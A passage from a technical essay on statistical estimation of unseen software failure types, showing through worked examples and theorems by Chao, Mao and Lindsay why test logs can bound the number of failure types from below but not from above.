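ACE, short for abundance-based coverage estimator, avoids this by applying the formula only to the rarer types. In the version that Colling describes, types seen more than ten times count as abundant, and the estimator adds them without any correction. For the rare types, with S_rare of them seen and N_rare triggerings between them, the steps are

C = 1 − f_1/N_rare

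γ² = (S_rare/C) · Σ k(k − 1) · f_k / (N_rare · (N_rare − 1)) − 1, or zero if this is negative

Ŝ_ACE = S_abundant + S_rare/C + (f_1/C) · γ²

where the sum runs from k = 1 to k = 10. For the system with 31 types, this gives 31.6.

The version of ACE for incidence data, such as test logs, is ICE, the incidence-based coverage estimator. Chao and Colwell credit the names ACE and ICE to Chazdon and colleagues in 1998. ICE uses the same logic as ACE but computes the variation slightly differently. It is undefined when every infrequent type is a singleton, because the estimated coverage is then zero (Pisces Conservation, *Chao & Lee 2*). The software that Colling describes switches to a Chao1 formula when ACE has the same problem.

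In the example system, the 20 common types are abundant, and the other 21.0 types expected in the log are rare. The rare types have 32.0 triggerings, 13.0 of which are from singletons, so their coverage is 0.593. Dividing 21.0 by 0.593 gives 35.3. The estimated γ² is only 0.069, which adds 1.5. With the 20 abundant types included, the ACE estimate is 56.8. ICE gives 56.1.

The true γ² among the intermediate and tail types is 5.7, more than eighty times the estimate. The formula for γ² depends on how many types share the 32 triggerings, which is the number the tester is trying to find. ACE substitutes S_rare/C, which is correct only when there is no variation. This gives 35 types instead of 230, so the triggerings look almost evenly spread. The unseen types would reveal the variation, so the correction is the smallest fraction of what it should be when the tail is longest.

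Chao and Lee knew about this problem, and Bunge and Fitzpatrick quote their finding that the estimates were "generally biased downward" because the method underestimated the variation. In *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population*, Cecconi, Gandolfi and Sastri (2008) object that the method is too sensitive to errors in the preliminary guess. One of their remedies is to solve for the total and the variation together, so that each is consistent with the other. In their tests, this did better on uneven populations, but the estimates varied too much from sample to sample. On the example system, it raises the estimate from 57 to 60.

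Even with the true γ² of 5.7, the formula gives a total of 181 instead of 250, because a straight line approximates e^(−λ) poorly over such a wide range. Cecconi and colleagues restrict their final method to γ² of at most 1 and report that the other estimators also seem to fail above that. They expect populations with γ² above 1 to be unusual, which may be reasonable for the letters of an alphabet (one of their test cases) but is harder to assume for software failures.

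In this example, any cut-off from about 7 to 25 gives an estimate of 57, and including the common types lowers it to 54. Colling warns that a very low cut-off can leave too few rare observations to estimate their coverage. It also biases the estimate, because some types that are as hard to trigger as the singletons will have appeared three or four times by luck, and the cut-off removes them from the rare group. With a cut-off of two and no correction for variation, the formula reduces to Chao1 plus half the number of singletons. For the example system without its tail, this gives 55.5 when the true total is 50.

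ACE can overshoot with the standard cut-off too. Adding five types with a detection probability of 0.0008 to the 30 intermediate types gives 35 in all. In 10,000 runs, each of the five would occur eight times on average. On expected counts, ACE returns 40.8 and Chao1 returns 34.9. The five easier types mostly stay below the cut-off, so they raise the estimated variation, which the straight-line approximation converts into unseen types that don't exist.

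### Populations of known size

Estimates can be checked against the true number in a few capture studies where the researchers knew how many animals or taxis there were. In one such study, which Chao reanalysed in 1987, 135 rabbits lived in a four-acre enclosure, and 18 nights of trapping caught 76 of them, 43 only once. The third-order jackknife, which Burnham and Overton had chosen for these data, gave an estimate of 159, while Chao's formula gave 134.

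The Edinburgh taxi data are more revealing because the amount of data varied. The population was about 420 taxis. Chao took 14 subsets of the sightings, each covering five occasions. The selected jackknife was too low on every subset, with estimates between 192 and 407, and only one of its 14 confidence intervals included 420. Chao's own formula gave estimates between 253 and 691, exceeding 420 on five subsets, but its confidence intervals were wider, and 13 of the 14 included 420.

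*Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations* (Ashbridge and Goudie, 2000) used a fuller set of ten occasions, on which observers saw 283 different taxis. The selected jackknife, which had been far too low on the smaller samples, gave 495. The first-order jackknife gave 411, and a coverage estimator of the Chao–Lee type gave 416. Chao's formula, with its factor of 9/10, gives 395 for these counts. For a population of 82 chipmunks, of which trappers caught 72, the jackknife gave 85 and the coverage estimator gave 79.

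These respectable results help to explain why ecologists like these estimators, but they come from populations with little or no hidden tail. Observers found two thirds of the taxis over ten occasions, and trappers found nearly nine tenths of the chipmunks. In their own simulations, Ashbridge and Goudie let the coefficient of variation range from 0.3 to 0.8 and said that much larger values were hard to justify empirically. That may well be true of animals of one species walking past the same traps, but failure types have no comparable reason to resemble each other.

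Chao's simulations included a somewhat harder case with 400 animals, half with a capture probability of 0.02 and half with 0.08, only a fourfold difference. The selected jackknife's estimates averaged 229 after five occasions, 310 after seven and 340 after ten. None of its intervals contained the true number after five occasions, and 70% did after ten.

### Agreement among the estimators

All the estimators give similar estimates on the example system's log, which might encourage a tester. The table compares these estimates with those for the same system without its 200 tail types.

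| Estimator | Example system (250 types) | Without the tail (50 types) |
|---|---|---|
| Chao1 | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| First-order jackknife | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Second-order jackknife | 61.5 | 55.5 |
| ACE | 56.8 | 50.6 |

The estimates in each column lie within a few types of each other. Those for the 50-type system are accurate or slightly high, while those for the 250-type system are too low by a factor of four or more. Adding 200 failure types changes each estimate by only 4 to 6 types, a difference that chance variation in a single campaign could easily hide.

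The estimators agree because they apply different formulas to the same few low counts, which come mostly from the intermediate types. If those counts contain almost no trace of the tail, another formula based on them is not an independent check. For Corbet's butterflies, Chao1 gives 714 species, ACE 712 and the first-order jackknife 738, but these figures put no upper limit on how many species were too rare for him to find.

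Colling describes a rule for choosing between jackknives that has the same problem. Under this rule, one switches from the first-order to the second-order jackknife when the first-order estimate is far below another estimate, such as Chao2, because the gap suggests remaining bias. In the example system the two estimates are 54 and 56, so the rule wouldn't call for a switch. Such agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, though a large gap can be a useful warning.

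Views on which estimator is best have changed. In 1993, Bunge and Fitzpatrick provisionally chose Chao and Lee's, hoping that its correction would handle unequal class sizes. Chao, who had helped develop most of the more elaborate estimators, wrote with Colwell in 2017 that, to their surprise, the earliest and simplest ones had turned out to be the most useful in biology.

Chao1 better supports a claim of "at least this many" failure types, because it is the only estimator in the table proven not to exceed the true total when computed on expected counts. The plain ratio S_obs/C has a similar property when computed over all types, but ACE loses it by adding the correction and the cut-off, and the jackknife doesn't have it either. On expected counts, the first-order jackknife gives 54 both for the example system after 10,000 runs and for the system without a tail after 20,000 runs. The example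 system has 250 failure types, but the system without a tail has only 50, so "at least 54 failure types" would be false for it.

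## What a long tail of nearly undetectable failure types does to the estimates

After 10,000 runs, the example system's log looks much like that of a system with 50 failure types. More runs must eventually reveal the other 200, but the estimate rises unevenly towards 250. It stays near 60 until 30,000 runs, then quadruples by 100,000 runs.

### The example system as testing continues

The table below gives the expected counts for longer and longer campaigns. Completeness is the number of types seen divided by the total. Apparent completeness uses the Chao1 estimate as the total, and true completeness uses the actual number of types, 250.

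| Runs | Types seen | Singletons | Doubletons | Chao1 | Apparent completeness | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 56.3 | 73% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 49.9 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 58.8 | 85% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 54.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 62.2 | 87% | 22% |
| 50,000 | 59.6 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 75% | 24% |
| 70,000 | 63.5 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 141.3 | 45% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 237.6 | 29% | 28% |
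| 1,000,000 | 176.4 | 73.6 | 36.8 | 250.0 | 71% | 71% |

Between 10,000 and 30,000 runs, the list of known types grows by 13 and the estimate by only 6. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 45–97 to 56–86. A tester who stopped at 30,000 runs would report having found seven eighths of the failure types, although 196 of the 250 remain undetected.

After 100,000 runs, the same tester would report that the campaign had found less than a third of the failure types, although the true share found would have risen slightly.

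### The false plateau

The estimate stalls because the campaign finds nearly all the intermediate types before the tail types begin to repeat. By 30,000 runs, it has found 95% of the intermediate types and 3% of the tail types. Tail types already account for 5.8 of the 10.3 singletons but almost none of the doubletons, because a type with λ = 0.03 has about one chance in 2,300 of appearing exactly twice.

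Chao1 would correctly estimate the number of unseen types in each group separately. The intermediate types have 4.5 singletons and 6.7 doubletons, which gives 1.5 unseen types. The tail types have 5.8 singletons and 0.087 doubletons, which gives 194. But the tester can't tell which singletons belong to the tail, so has to pool the counts. The formula then in effect divides the tail's singletons by the intermediate types' doubletons, and gives 7.8 unseen types instead of 196.

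Tail types make up most of the singletons from about 27,000 runs onwards, but they don't make up most of the doubletons until about 74,000. Between those two points, Chao1 rises mainly because intermediate types that had appeared twice appear a third time and no longer count as doubletons, which shrinks the formula's denominator.

The estimate of 238 at 100,000 runs is close to the truth, but it depends on an expected count of about one doubleton. A real campaign of that length would have a 38% chance of recording no doubletons, a 37% chance of recording one, and a 25% chance of recording two or more. With 69 types seen and 18 singletons, Chao1 would give 222 types for no doubletons, 231 for one, 150 for two, and 123 for three. The confidence interval based on the expected counts runs from 98 to about 1,060. It includes the true total, as the interval at 70,000 runs already did, but it is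 too wide to be of much use to the tester.

The first-order jackknife doesn't jump at all. It gives 65 at 30,000 runs and 87 at 100,000.

### A tail without a gap

The example system has a hundredfold gap between its intermediate and tail types, and one might blame the gap for the trouble. A tail without any gap causes a different error. Let N(x) be the number of failure types with a detection probability above x, and suppose that for small x

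N(x) ≈ c · x^(−α), with α between 0 and 1

This is a power law, so with α = 0.5, lowering the threshold x by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of types by ten. The number of types is unlimited, but their detection probabilities have a finite sum because α is below 1, so the average number of types triggered per run is finite.

The limits for the frequency counts come from urn theory, in which balls fall at random into infinitely many boxes. Each box represents a failure type, and a box with exactly one ball represents a singleton. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman survey this theory in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (2007) and credit Karlin with the first systematic study of how the counts grow.

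To derive the limits, start with the chance of seeing a type with probability p, and write it as an integral:

1 − e^(−np) = ∫ n · e^(−nx) dx, for x from 0 to p

Adding this up over all types counts each x once for every type with a probability above x, which is N(x) times. Therefore

E[S_obs] = ∫ n · e^(−nx) · N(x) dx ≈ c · Γ(1 − α) · n^α

where Γ is the gamma function, whose value here doesn't depend on n. The number of types seen grows like n^α and never levels off.

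The singletons and doubletons follow from the slope and curvature of this growth curve:

E[f_1] = n · (dE[S_obs]/dn) ≈ α · E[S_obs]

E[f_2] = −(n²/2) · (d²E[S_obs]/dn²) ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) · E[S_obs]

In a long campaign, f_1/S_obs therefore tends to α and f_2/S_obs tends to α(1 − α)/2. Putting these into Chao1 gives

Ŝ ≈ S_obs · (1 + α²/(α(1 − α))) = S_obs/(1 − α)

Under Chao1, the estimated share of types found thus settles at 1 − α, and further testing does not raise it. That share is 50% when α = 0.5 and 80% when α = 0.2. The true share is zero in both cases because the number of types is unlimited. Chao's inequality still holds, because any finite estimate is below an infinite total.

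Suppose failure type number i has a detection probability of 0.25/i² per run. A run then triggers 0.41 failure types on average, which seems unremarkable. After 10,000 runs, the tester has seen 88 types and Chao1 estimates a total of 177. After 40,000 runs, the tester has already seen 177 types, and the estimate has risen to 354. After a million runs, the tester has seen 886 types and the estimate is 1,772.

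Real software has finitely many failure types, but Chao1 can still greatly underestimate their number. If the list in this example ended at type 10,000, a million runs would reveal 861 types and Chao1 would give about 1,650, or roughly a sixth of the total.

These ratios hold for single campaigns as well as on average. Gnedin and colleagues report Karlin's proof that the number of occupied boxes, divided by its expected value, tends to 1 with probability 1. They also show that the same ratio for boxes with exactly one or two balls tends to 1 in probability, provided the expected number of such boxes grows without limit.

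In the urn model each ball lands in one box, whereas a test run can trigger several failures. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) covers this case without assuming that types occur independently, as long as there is a limit on how many types one run can trigger. Under a somewhat stricter version of the power law, f_1/S_obs converges to α with an error of order n^(−α/2). This convergence is slow, since with α = 0.5 a campaign must be 10,000 times as long to make the error ten times smaller.

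### How unequal failure rates are in real software

Adams's 1984 study of IBM software treated the failures from each defect as a random process with its own rate. About 2% of the defects caused most of the failures that users experienced. About a third caused failures so seldom that they hardly mattered in practice, but each of these defects would still add one to a count of failure types.

Nagel and Skrivan (1982) measured the rates of individual errors experimentally in *Software reliability*, a Boeing study for NASA. Two programmers each wrote programs for three specifications. The testers ran each program on random inputs and compared its output with that of an established program for the same task. When the outputs differed, they recorded the error and the number of executions since the previous one, corrected the error and continued. When a stopping rule ended the sequence, they put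 all the errors back and started again, 50 times for each program.

Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the experiment to more experienced programmers and to assembly language. They estimated each error's probability by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of executions during which it was still in the program.

Shape of Code's 2018 blog post about the first experiment, *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis*, says that the total number of faults can't be estimated from repeats if each fault is repaired as it appears. That is true within a single sequence, but an error can reappear after a restart. Each restart can therefore count as one sampling unit, and Chao1 can be applied to the number of restarts in which each error appeared. The table gives the results for five programs, each labeled with a letter for the programmer and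 a number for the specification. The probabilities come from Nagel and colleagues, and the last column gives the Chao1 estimates calculated from their counts.

| Program | Errors found | Highest probability | Lowest probability | Errors found in only one restart | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.000017 | 2 | 11.0 |
| B1 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.000027 | 0 | 7.0 |
| D1 | 4 | 0.00094 | 0.0000034 | 1 | 4.0 |
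| E1 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.0000058 | 1 | 7.0 |
| D3 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.0000040 | 3 | 19.4 |

In program D3, the most probable error was over 100,000 times as likely as the least probable. Program E1 resembles the example system. Six of its errors each appeared in at least 49 of the 50 restarts, and the seventh, about 60 times rarer than the next rarest, appeared in one. With one singleton and no doubletons, Chao1 adds nothing to the count, so the estimate doesn't indicate that other errors as rare as the seventh might exist.

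The lowest probabilities in the table depend as much on the length of the experiment as on the software. Three errors in D3 share the estimate 0.000004 because each occurred once in about 250,000 executions. A much rarer error would probably not have appeared, so the true spread of probabilities may be wider than the measured one.

Detection probabilities also depend on how the testers choose inputs. One error in program A3 occurred about once in 100 executions under the original input distribution. When Nagel and colleagues changed the distribution, it did not occur in any of the 50 restarts, although it was still in the code. The other nine errors each appeared in at least seven restarts, so there were no singletons and Chao1 would have given an estimate of nine. The missing error may have become very rare or impossible to trigger, and the counts don't show which.

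Both NASA studies found that the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line as the testers corrected more errors. Dunham and Pierce found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with radar-tracking software. This suggests that error probabilities fall by a roughly constant factor from one error to the next. In D3, the average factor was about 2.3.

If such a sequence went on forever, the number of types seen would grow like σ · ln n, where σ is 1 divided by the logarithm of the factor. The slope and curvature formulas then give σ singletons and σ/2 doubletons, so Chao1 adds σ types to the observed count, however long the campaign runs. For a factor of 2.3, σ is about 1.2. Apparent completeness would approach 100% even though new types would keep appearing.

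The same question arises for language models. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that within a fixed area of use, the number of known failure modes grows no faster than logarithmically, up to some ceiling. It bases this on published classifications with roughly 8 to 20 categories, and adopts 1.85 as a cautious value for σ. If growth were exactly logarithmic with that σ, Chao1 would add fewer than two modes to a list of 17, so the list would look 90% complete wherever the ceiling was. Under the alternative the paper mentions, a power law with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6, the list would look 40% to 60% complete. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how the number of modes grows within one area as failures accumulate, and its final counts can't distinguish the two curves. Its categories are also labels chosen by researchers, each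 of which may cover many failure types.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They reason that an input reaches a fault only by passing a series of branches in the program, and that multiplying many branch probabilities produces roughly this shape. They cite Mullen, who found that a log-normal distribution fitted Adams's data better than the power law Adams had used. For seven releases of IBM and Stratus software, Mullen estimated the standard deviation of the logarithm at between 2.6 and 3.5. The middle 95% of failure rates would then span a factor of between about 20,000 and a million.

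Chao1 underestimates the number of failure types by less when the tail is log-normal than when it follows a power law. Suppose a system has 1,000 failure types, and the natural log of their rates has a standard deviation of 3. When the campaign is long enough to trigger the median type once on average, the tester sees about 570 types and Chao1 gives about 680. With ten times as many runs, the figures are about 810 and 880. The estimate rises slowly towards the true total as the campaign gets longer.

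Bishop and Bloomfield also studied a program of over 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, using 28 of its documented faults. The supposedly correct version crashed in about 1% of the tests. They could not identify the cause, so they excluded those tests from the failure rates. Even a well-studied program can evidently have failure types missing from its catalogue of faults.

More recently, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that AI coding agents had written to the same missile-defence specification, running each on a million random inputs. The programs gave an average of 387 wrong outputs each, and the failures were concentrated in a few recurring families of bugs. These counts are totals per program, so they don't show how much failure rates vary among failure types.

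Shape of Code's *Mutating Lean proofs looking for issues* (2026), a page that also carries an earlier post on fault rates, reports a reanalysis in which 14 of the programs had exactly 421 wrong outputs each. Two of these programs, run on five further sets of a million inputs, gave 2,086 and 2,080 wrong outputs in total. They therefore did not contain exactly the same mistakes, but their totals differed by only about one per million inputs. That difference is about as rare as a tail type in the example system, and it did not show up in the totals from the first million inputs.

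### What diagnostics can show

A tester can recompute the estimate at several points in the campaign. If it clearly keeps rising, the campaign is reaching harder types and the latest estimate is probably also too low. In the example system, the rise is clear by 70,000 runs, but the increase of 6 between 10,000 and 30,000 runs is too small to distinguish from sampling error, because the estimate at 10,000 runs has a standard error of about 11.

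The number of singletons per doubleton can give an earlier warning. If the rare types share one expected trigger count λ, this ratio is 2/λ, so doubling the number of runs should halve it. In the example system, the ratio is 2.4 at 10,000 runs, 1.5 at both 20,000 and 30,000, 3.8 at 50,000, and 18.6 at 100,000. With a shared λ, it should have been about 0.8 at 30,000 runs, but there were only about ten singletons and seven doubletons, so chance could explain much of the difference. Under a power law, the ratio settles at 2/(1 − α), which is 4 for α = 0.5.

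When the counts are large, the tester can also check whether a power law fits. If it does, f_1/S_obs and 1 − 2f_2/f_1 should both be close to α. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (Daley and Smith, 2016) gives an example from immunology. A sample of 992,830 T-cell receptor sequences from one child contained 705,621 distinct types, with 603,776 singletons and 73,628 doubletons. The two formulas give 0.86 and 0.76, so a pure power law doesn't fit well. But the sample has more than eight singletons for every doubleton, which leaves little doubt that many types are missing from it, and Chao1 gives an estimate of 3.2 million types in total.

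A warning can also be false, because repeats of a known failure type that are misfiled as new types create singletons, and a change in the tests partway through a campaign can make the estimates rise. To check for such a change, the tester can shuffle the order of the runs and recompute the sequence of estimates. In Eriksson's data set of messages on a social network, predictions looked excellent in shuffled order and much worse in the true order, which suggests that the probabilities had not stayed constant.

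If none of these checks finds a problem, the tail types may be too rare to affect them. Suppose the example system's tail types were ten times rarer, with a detection probability of one in ten million. On expected counts, Chao1 would give 51 at 30,000 runs, 52 at 50,000 and 53 at 70,000. After 100,000 runs, a typical log would contain 52 types, two singletons and no doubletons, and the estimate would again be 53. The estimate would be more stable than with the original tail, but the campaign would look 98% complete with 198 types missing.

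Nagel and colleagues recorded an even flatter result for two programs written to an easier specification. Each program revealed one error, then no others in 25,000 further executions of the first program and 22,000 of the second. No finite number of clean runs can rule out rare errors. If the first program had contained ten more errors, each with a probability of one in a million per execution, the chance of seeing none of them in those 25,000 executions would still have been 78%.

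## Why test data cannot set an upper limit on the number of failure types

In 1991 I. J. Good told Bunge and Fitzpatrick that he didn't think anyone could usually estimate the number of unseen species, only an approximate lower bound on it. He reasoned that there is always a chance of "a very large number of extremely rare species". Harris had made much the same point in 1959.

Later theorems make this precise, and they apply to every estimator and confidence interval that uses only the frequency counts.

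### Two hundred tail types or two thousand

Suppose the example system had 2,000 tail types, each with a detection probability of 0.0000001, instead of 200 with a probability of 0.000001 each. Everything else stays the same, and the tester again makes 10,000 runs.

| Expected value | 200 tail types | 2,000 tail types |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen | 40.95 | 40.96 |
| Singletons | 13.02 | 13.03 |
| Doubletons | 5.53 | 5.52 |
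| Chao1 estimate | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| True total | 250 | 2,050 |

The truth has grown by 1,800 failure types and the estimate by less than a tenth of one.

A more sophisticated formula would do no better. In both systems, the tail types together cause an average of two triggerings per campaign. Each of these almost always comes from a different type, so it adds one more singleton to the log. The logs can differ only when two triggerings come from the same tail type, which has a probability of about 1% with 200 tail types and 0.1% with 2,000. If a tester had to guess which of the two systems, chosen by a coin toss, had produced a log, the best possible rule would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

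A longer campaign would distinguish these two systems. After 300,000 runs, the 200 tail types would produce 6.7 doubletons on average, and the 2,000 tail types only 0.9. After a million runs, Chao1 gives the correct total for the example system. But if the system had 2,000 further types, each with a detection probability of one in ten billion per run, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none of them.

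### How the odds can jump

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, turned Good's remark into a set of theorems. They treat each type's trigger count as a Poisson variable and its expected count λ as a random draw from a mixing distribution, the distribution of expected trigger counts across failure types. The quantity they study is the odds that a type is unseen:

θ = P(unseen) / P(seen)

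The total number of types is about S_obs · (1 + θ), so an upper limit on the total requires an upper limit on θ. In the example system, θ is 209/41, or 5.1, but with 2,000 tail types it is 49.

A type with expected count λ goes unseen with probability e^(−λ), so for every such type in the log there are on average

e^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)) = 1/(e^λ − 1)

others like it that the campaign missed. For an intermediate type (λ = 1) this is 0.58, and for a tail type (λ = 0.01) it is 99.5. The overall odds are the average of 1/(e^λ − 1) over the types in the log. When λ is small the expression is close to 1/λ, which has no upper limit.

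In a slightly different system, a small share π of the types in the log comes from a new group whose expected count is π², and the other types keep their old proportions.

The effect on the data is small. Each type in the log is an ordinary one with probability 1 − π, so the probability that any given statement about its trigger count is true changes by at most π. Mao and Lindsay add up the absolute changes in probability over all possible counts. This includes every shift twice, as a loss at one count and a gain at another, so their limit is 2π.

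The new group adds π/(e^(π²) − 1), or about 1/π, to the odds. As π shrinks towards zero, the data become indistinguishable from those of the original system, while the odds grow without limit. The table shows this for the example system, with the expected number of types seen held at 41.

| Share π | Expected count per new type | Odds θ | Total number of types | Chance that a log of 41 types contains a new type |
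|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.1 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 105 | 4,300 | 34% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,005 | 41,200 | 4.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 10,005 | 410,000 | 0.4% |

The odds are a discontinuous function of the distribution of the visible data. Knowing that distribution accurately enough means knowing a continuous quantity, such as the share of singletons, accurately too, but no accuracy short of perfection is enough for the odds, because every neighbourhood of the true distribution, however small, contains others with arbitrarily large odds. This holds for every mixing distribution, including those of systems with no tail.

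### What this rules out

One consequence, which Mao and Lindsay prove, is that no estimator of the odds is both locally unbiased and locally informative. An estimator is locally unbiased if its average equals the true odds for the system at hand and for all systems whose data have nearly the same distribution. It is locally informative if its mean square stays below some finite limit for those systems.

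For the systems in the table, an unbiased estimator has to average 5.1 for the original and 1,005 for the one with π = 0.001. But 96% of the logs from the altered system contain no new type and look exactly like logs from the original. The difference has to come from the remaining 4%, where the estimator must average about 25,000. Smaller values of π require larger estimates on fewer logs, so the variance has no upper limit.

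Requiring only that the bias disappear in large samples doesn't help, since Mao and Lindsay prove a corresponding theorem for that case. They also show that if a sequence of estimators brings the bias down to zero for all systems near a given one, its mean square must grow without limit. This is a problem for the higher-order jackknives. Bunge and Fitzpatrick also credit Engen with showing in 1978 that the bias of any estimator based on the frequency counts can be arbitrarily large, depending on the population.

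The consequence for confidence intervals matters more to a tester. Suppose somebody offers a method for calculating a 95% upper limit U on the odds. The method is valid if, for every possible system, U is at least as large as the true odds in at least 95% of campaigns. The argument then takes three steps:

- For the system with π = 0.0001, validity means that U is at least 10,005 in at least 95% of campaigns.
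- A log of 41 types from that system differs from one from the original system with a probability of at most 0.4%. So for the original system too, U must be at least 10,005 in at least 94.6% of campaigns, although the true odds are 5.1.
- Letting π go to zero raises 10,005 to infinity and 94.6% to 95%.

A valid 95% upper limit on the odds must therefore be infinite with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the system. One can meet this requirement without any testing by randomly reporting "infinity" 95% of the time and zero otherwise, and no valid method can report a finite limit more often.

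Intervals with two finite ends have the same problem. If a method is certain to give a finite upper end for any one system, then there are other systems for which the chance that its interval contains the true odds is arbitrarily close to zero. The usual Chao1 interval, which runs from 45 to 97 for the example system, always has a finite upper end when the formula is defined.

### From the odds to the number of types

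The number of types seen also carries a little information about the total, so Mao and Lindsay prove a separate theorem for the total itself. It needs no large-sample approximation. Let S be the number of types and ρ the chance that a randomly drawn type shows up in the campaign. A valid 95% upper limit on S is then infinite with a probability of at least

A(S, ρ) − 0.05

where A is the overlap between two distributions for the number of types seen, found by taking the smaller of the two probabilities at each value and adding them up. One distribution is binomial, with S types that each have a chance ρ of appearing. The other is a Poisson distribution with the same mean, which is what a nearly unlimited number of nearly undetectable types would produce.

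When ρ is small, the two distributions are nearly the same. For the example system, ρ is 0.16 and the overlap is about 0.96, so the upper limit must be infinite in at least 91% of campaigns. When ρ is large, the binomial distribution is narrower than the Poisson, so the overlap is smaller and the guaranteed minimum percentage is lower. For the system without a tail (50 types, ρ = 0.78), that minimum is about 60%. If the campaign is certain to find every type and there are at least 64 of them, the overlap is below 0.05 and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

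The gap is real but useless to a tester. For example, the rule "report ten million if the campaign finds exactly 64 types, and infinity otherwise" is a valid 95% upper limit in Mao and Lindsay's model, because when the total exceeds ten million, the chance of finding exactly 64 types is never above 5%. The rule almost always gives a finite answer for a system with 64 easily triggered types, but only because 64 happens to be the number built into it.

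Even this trick depends on treating the types as random draws. In the sampling model used for the example system, every type has a fixed detection probability, and a simpler argument gives the full 95%. Suppose we add K types to a system with S types, and the new types are so rare that a campaign has less than one chance in a thousand of triggering any of them. A valid upper limit must be at least S + K in 95% of campaigns on the enlarged system. At least 99.9% of all campaigns on the enlarged system produce the same log as they would on the original, so the limit must also be at least S + K in at least 94.9% of campaigns on the original. Making the added types rarer brings this figure as close to 95% as we like, and the argument works for any K.

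### Why lower limits survive

Test data can still set a lower limit on the number of failure types. Although adding almost undetectable types makes no visible difference to the log we would expect, removing types eventually leaves too few to explain the singletons, which are the types that appear only once.

Mao and Lindsay show that the odds are lower semicontinuous. A slight change in the distribution of the data can raise the odds by any amount, but a slight enough change cannot lower them by much. The proof uses a sequence of lower bounds on the odds, of which Chao's is the first. Each bound changes smoothly with the data, and the sequence increases to the true odds, so any system with nearly the same data must have odds at least nearly as high.

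What counts as "slight enough" depends on the system. Removing the tail from the example system lowers the odds from 5.1 to 0.28 and the share of singletons among the types seen from 31.8% to 28.3%. A log of 41 types is far too short to show that difference in the singleton share, but a log of several thousand types in the same proportions would show it clearly.

In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, Donoho (1988) had already worked out the general method for quantities of this kind. One of his examples is the number of peaks in a distribution. A sample can support the claim that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are at most three, because a fourth might be too small to notice. To get a lower limit, the analyst takes the set of all distributions close enough to the observed one that the set includes the true distribution with 95% probability. The smallest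 value of the quantity in that set is a 95% lower limit. For the odds of being unseen, the largest value in the set is infinite.

Mao and Lindsay applied the method to two data sets. In the first, 55 households in an Indian village had at least one case of cholera, and other households were affected but had no cases. Chao1 estimates 87 affected households, and Donoho's method gives a 95% lower limit of about 69. In the second, 2,586 fragments of genetic sequence came from 1,825 different genes. Chao1 estimates 5,889 genes, and the 95% lower limit is about 4,400.

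Assuming so little makes the limit low. With only 41 types in the log, the collection of plausible distributions is wide. For the example system, it includes one with odds of 0.08, so the 95% lower limit on the number of failure types is at most 44, although the true number is 250.

### Different totals with exactly the same visible data

In Mao and Lindsay's model, the mixing distribution is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. The problem comes from different mixing distributions that produce nearly the same data distribution. With a fixed number of sampling occasions, two different mixing distributions can produce exactly the same data distribution.

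Suppose a tester runs two rounds of tests and records which failure types appear in each. One system has 64 types, each with a 50% chance of appearing in a round. Another has 100, of which 80 have a 20% chance and 20 have an 80% chance.

| Expected number of types | 64-type system | 100-type system |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in both rounds | 16 | 16 |
| Seen in one round | 32 | 32 |
| Unseen | 16 | 52 |

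Larger systems wouldn't help. With 64 million types in one system and 100 million in the other, each log would still contain two types seen once for every type seen twice. Chao's formula, with its factor of 1/2 for two rounds, gives 64 million in both cases.

The match follows from the binomial distribution. With T rounds, the chance of seeing a type exactly x times is a polynomial in p whose powers run from p^x to p^T. The expected visible counts therefore depend only on the sums of p, p², and so on up to p^T over all types. In the example, both systems have a sum of 32 for p and 16 for p², so their expected visible counts after two rounds are the same.

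Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that the size of an animal population is not identifiable when capture probabilities vary, unless the analyst imposes conditions. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that this is a serious problem in practice, because reasonable-looking models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes, and larger samples don't show which size is correct.

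Giving every animal at least some minimum chance of capture does not solve the problem, though Huggins had suggested it might. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gave a counterexample with two populations sampled on six occasions. In one population the capture probabilities are spread evenly between 0.0085 and 0.76, and in the other they take just three values, from 0.16 to 0.69. Every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once, and the data on caught animals have exactly the same distribution in both populations. If researchers catch 100 animals, one model implies 22 uncaught and the other 15.

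That disagreement is modest, but Link found a larger one when comparing two common models for unequal capture probabilities, the logit-normal and the beta. Over five occasions, the two models' shares of animals caught once, twice and so on agree to within about 0.001. Yet for 100 animals caught, the logit-normal model implies 83 uncaught and the beta model implies 156. The shares don't match exactly in this case, but telling the models apart would take an extremely large sample.

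### The replies to Link

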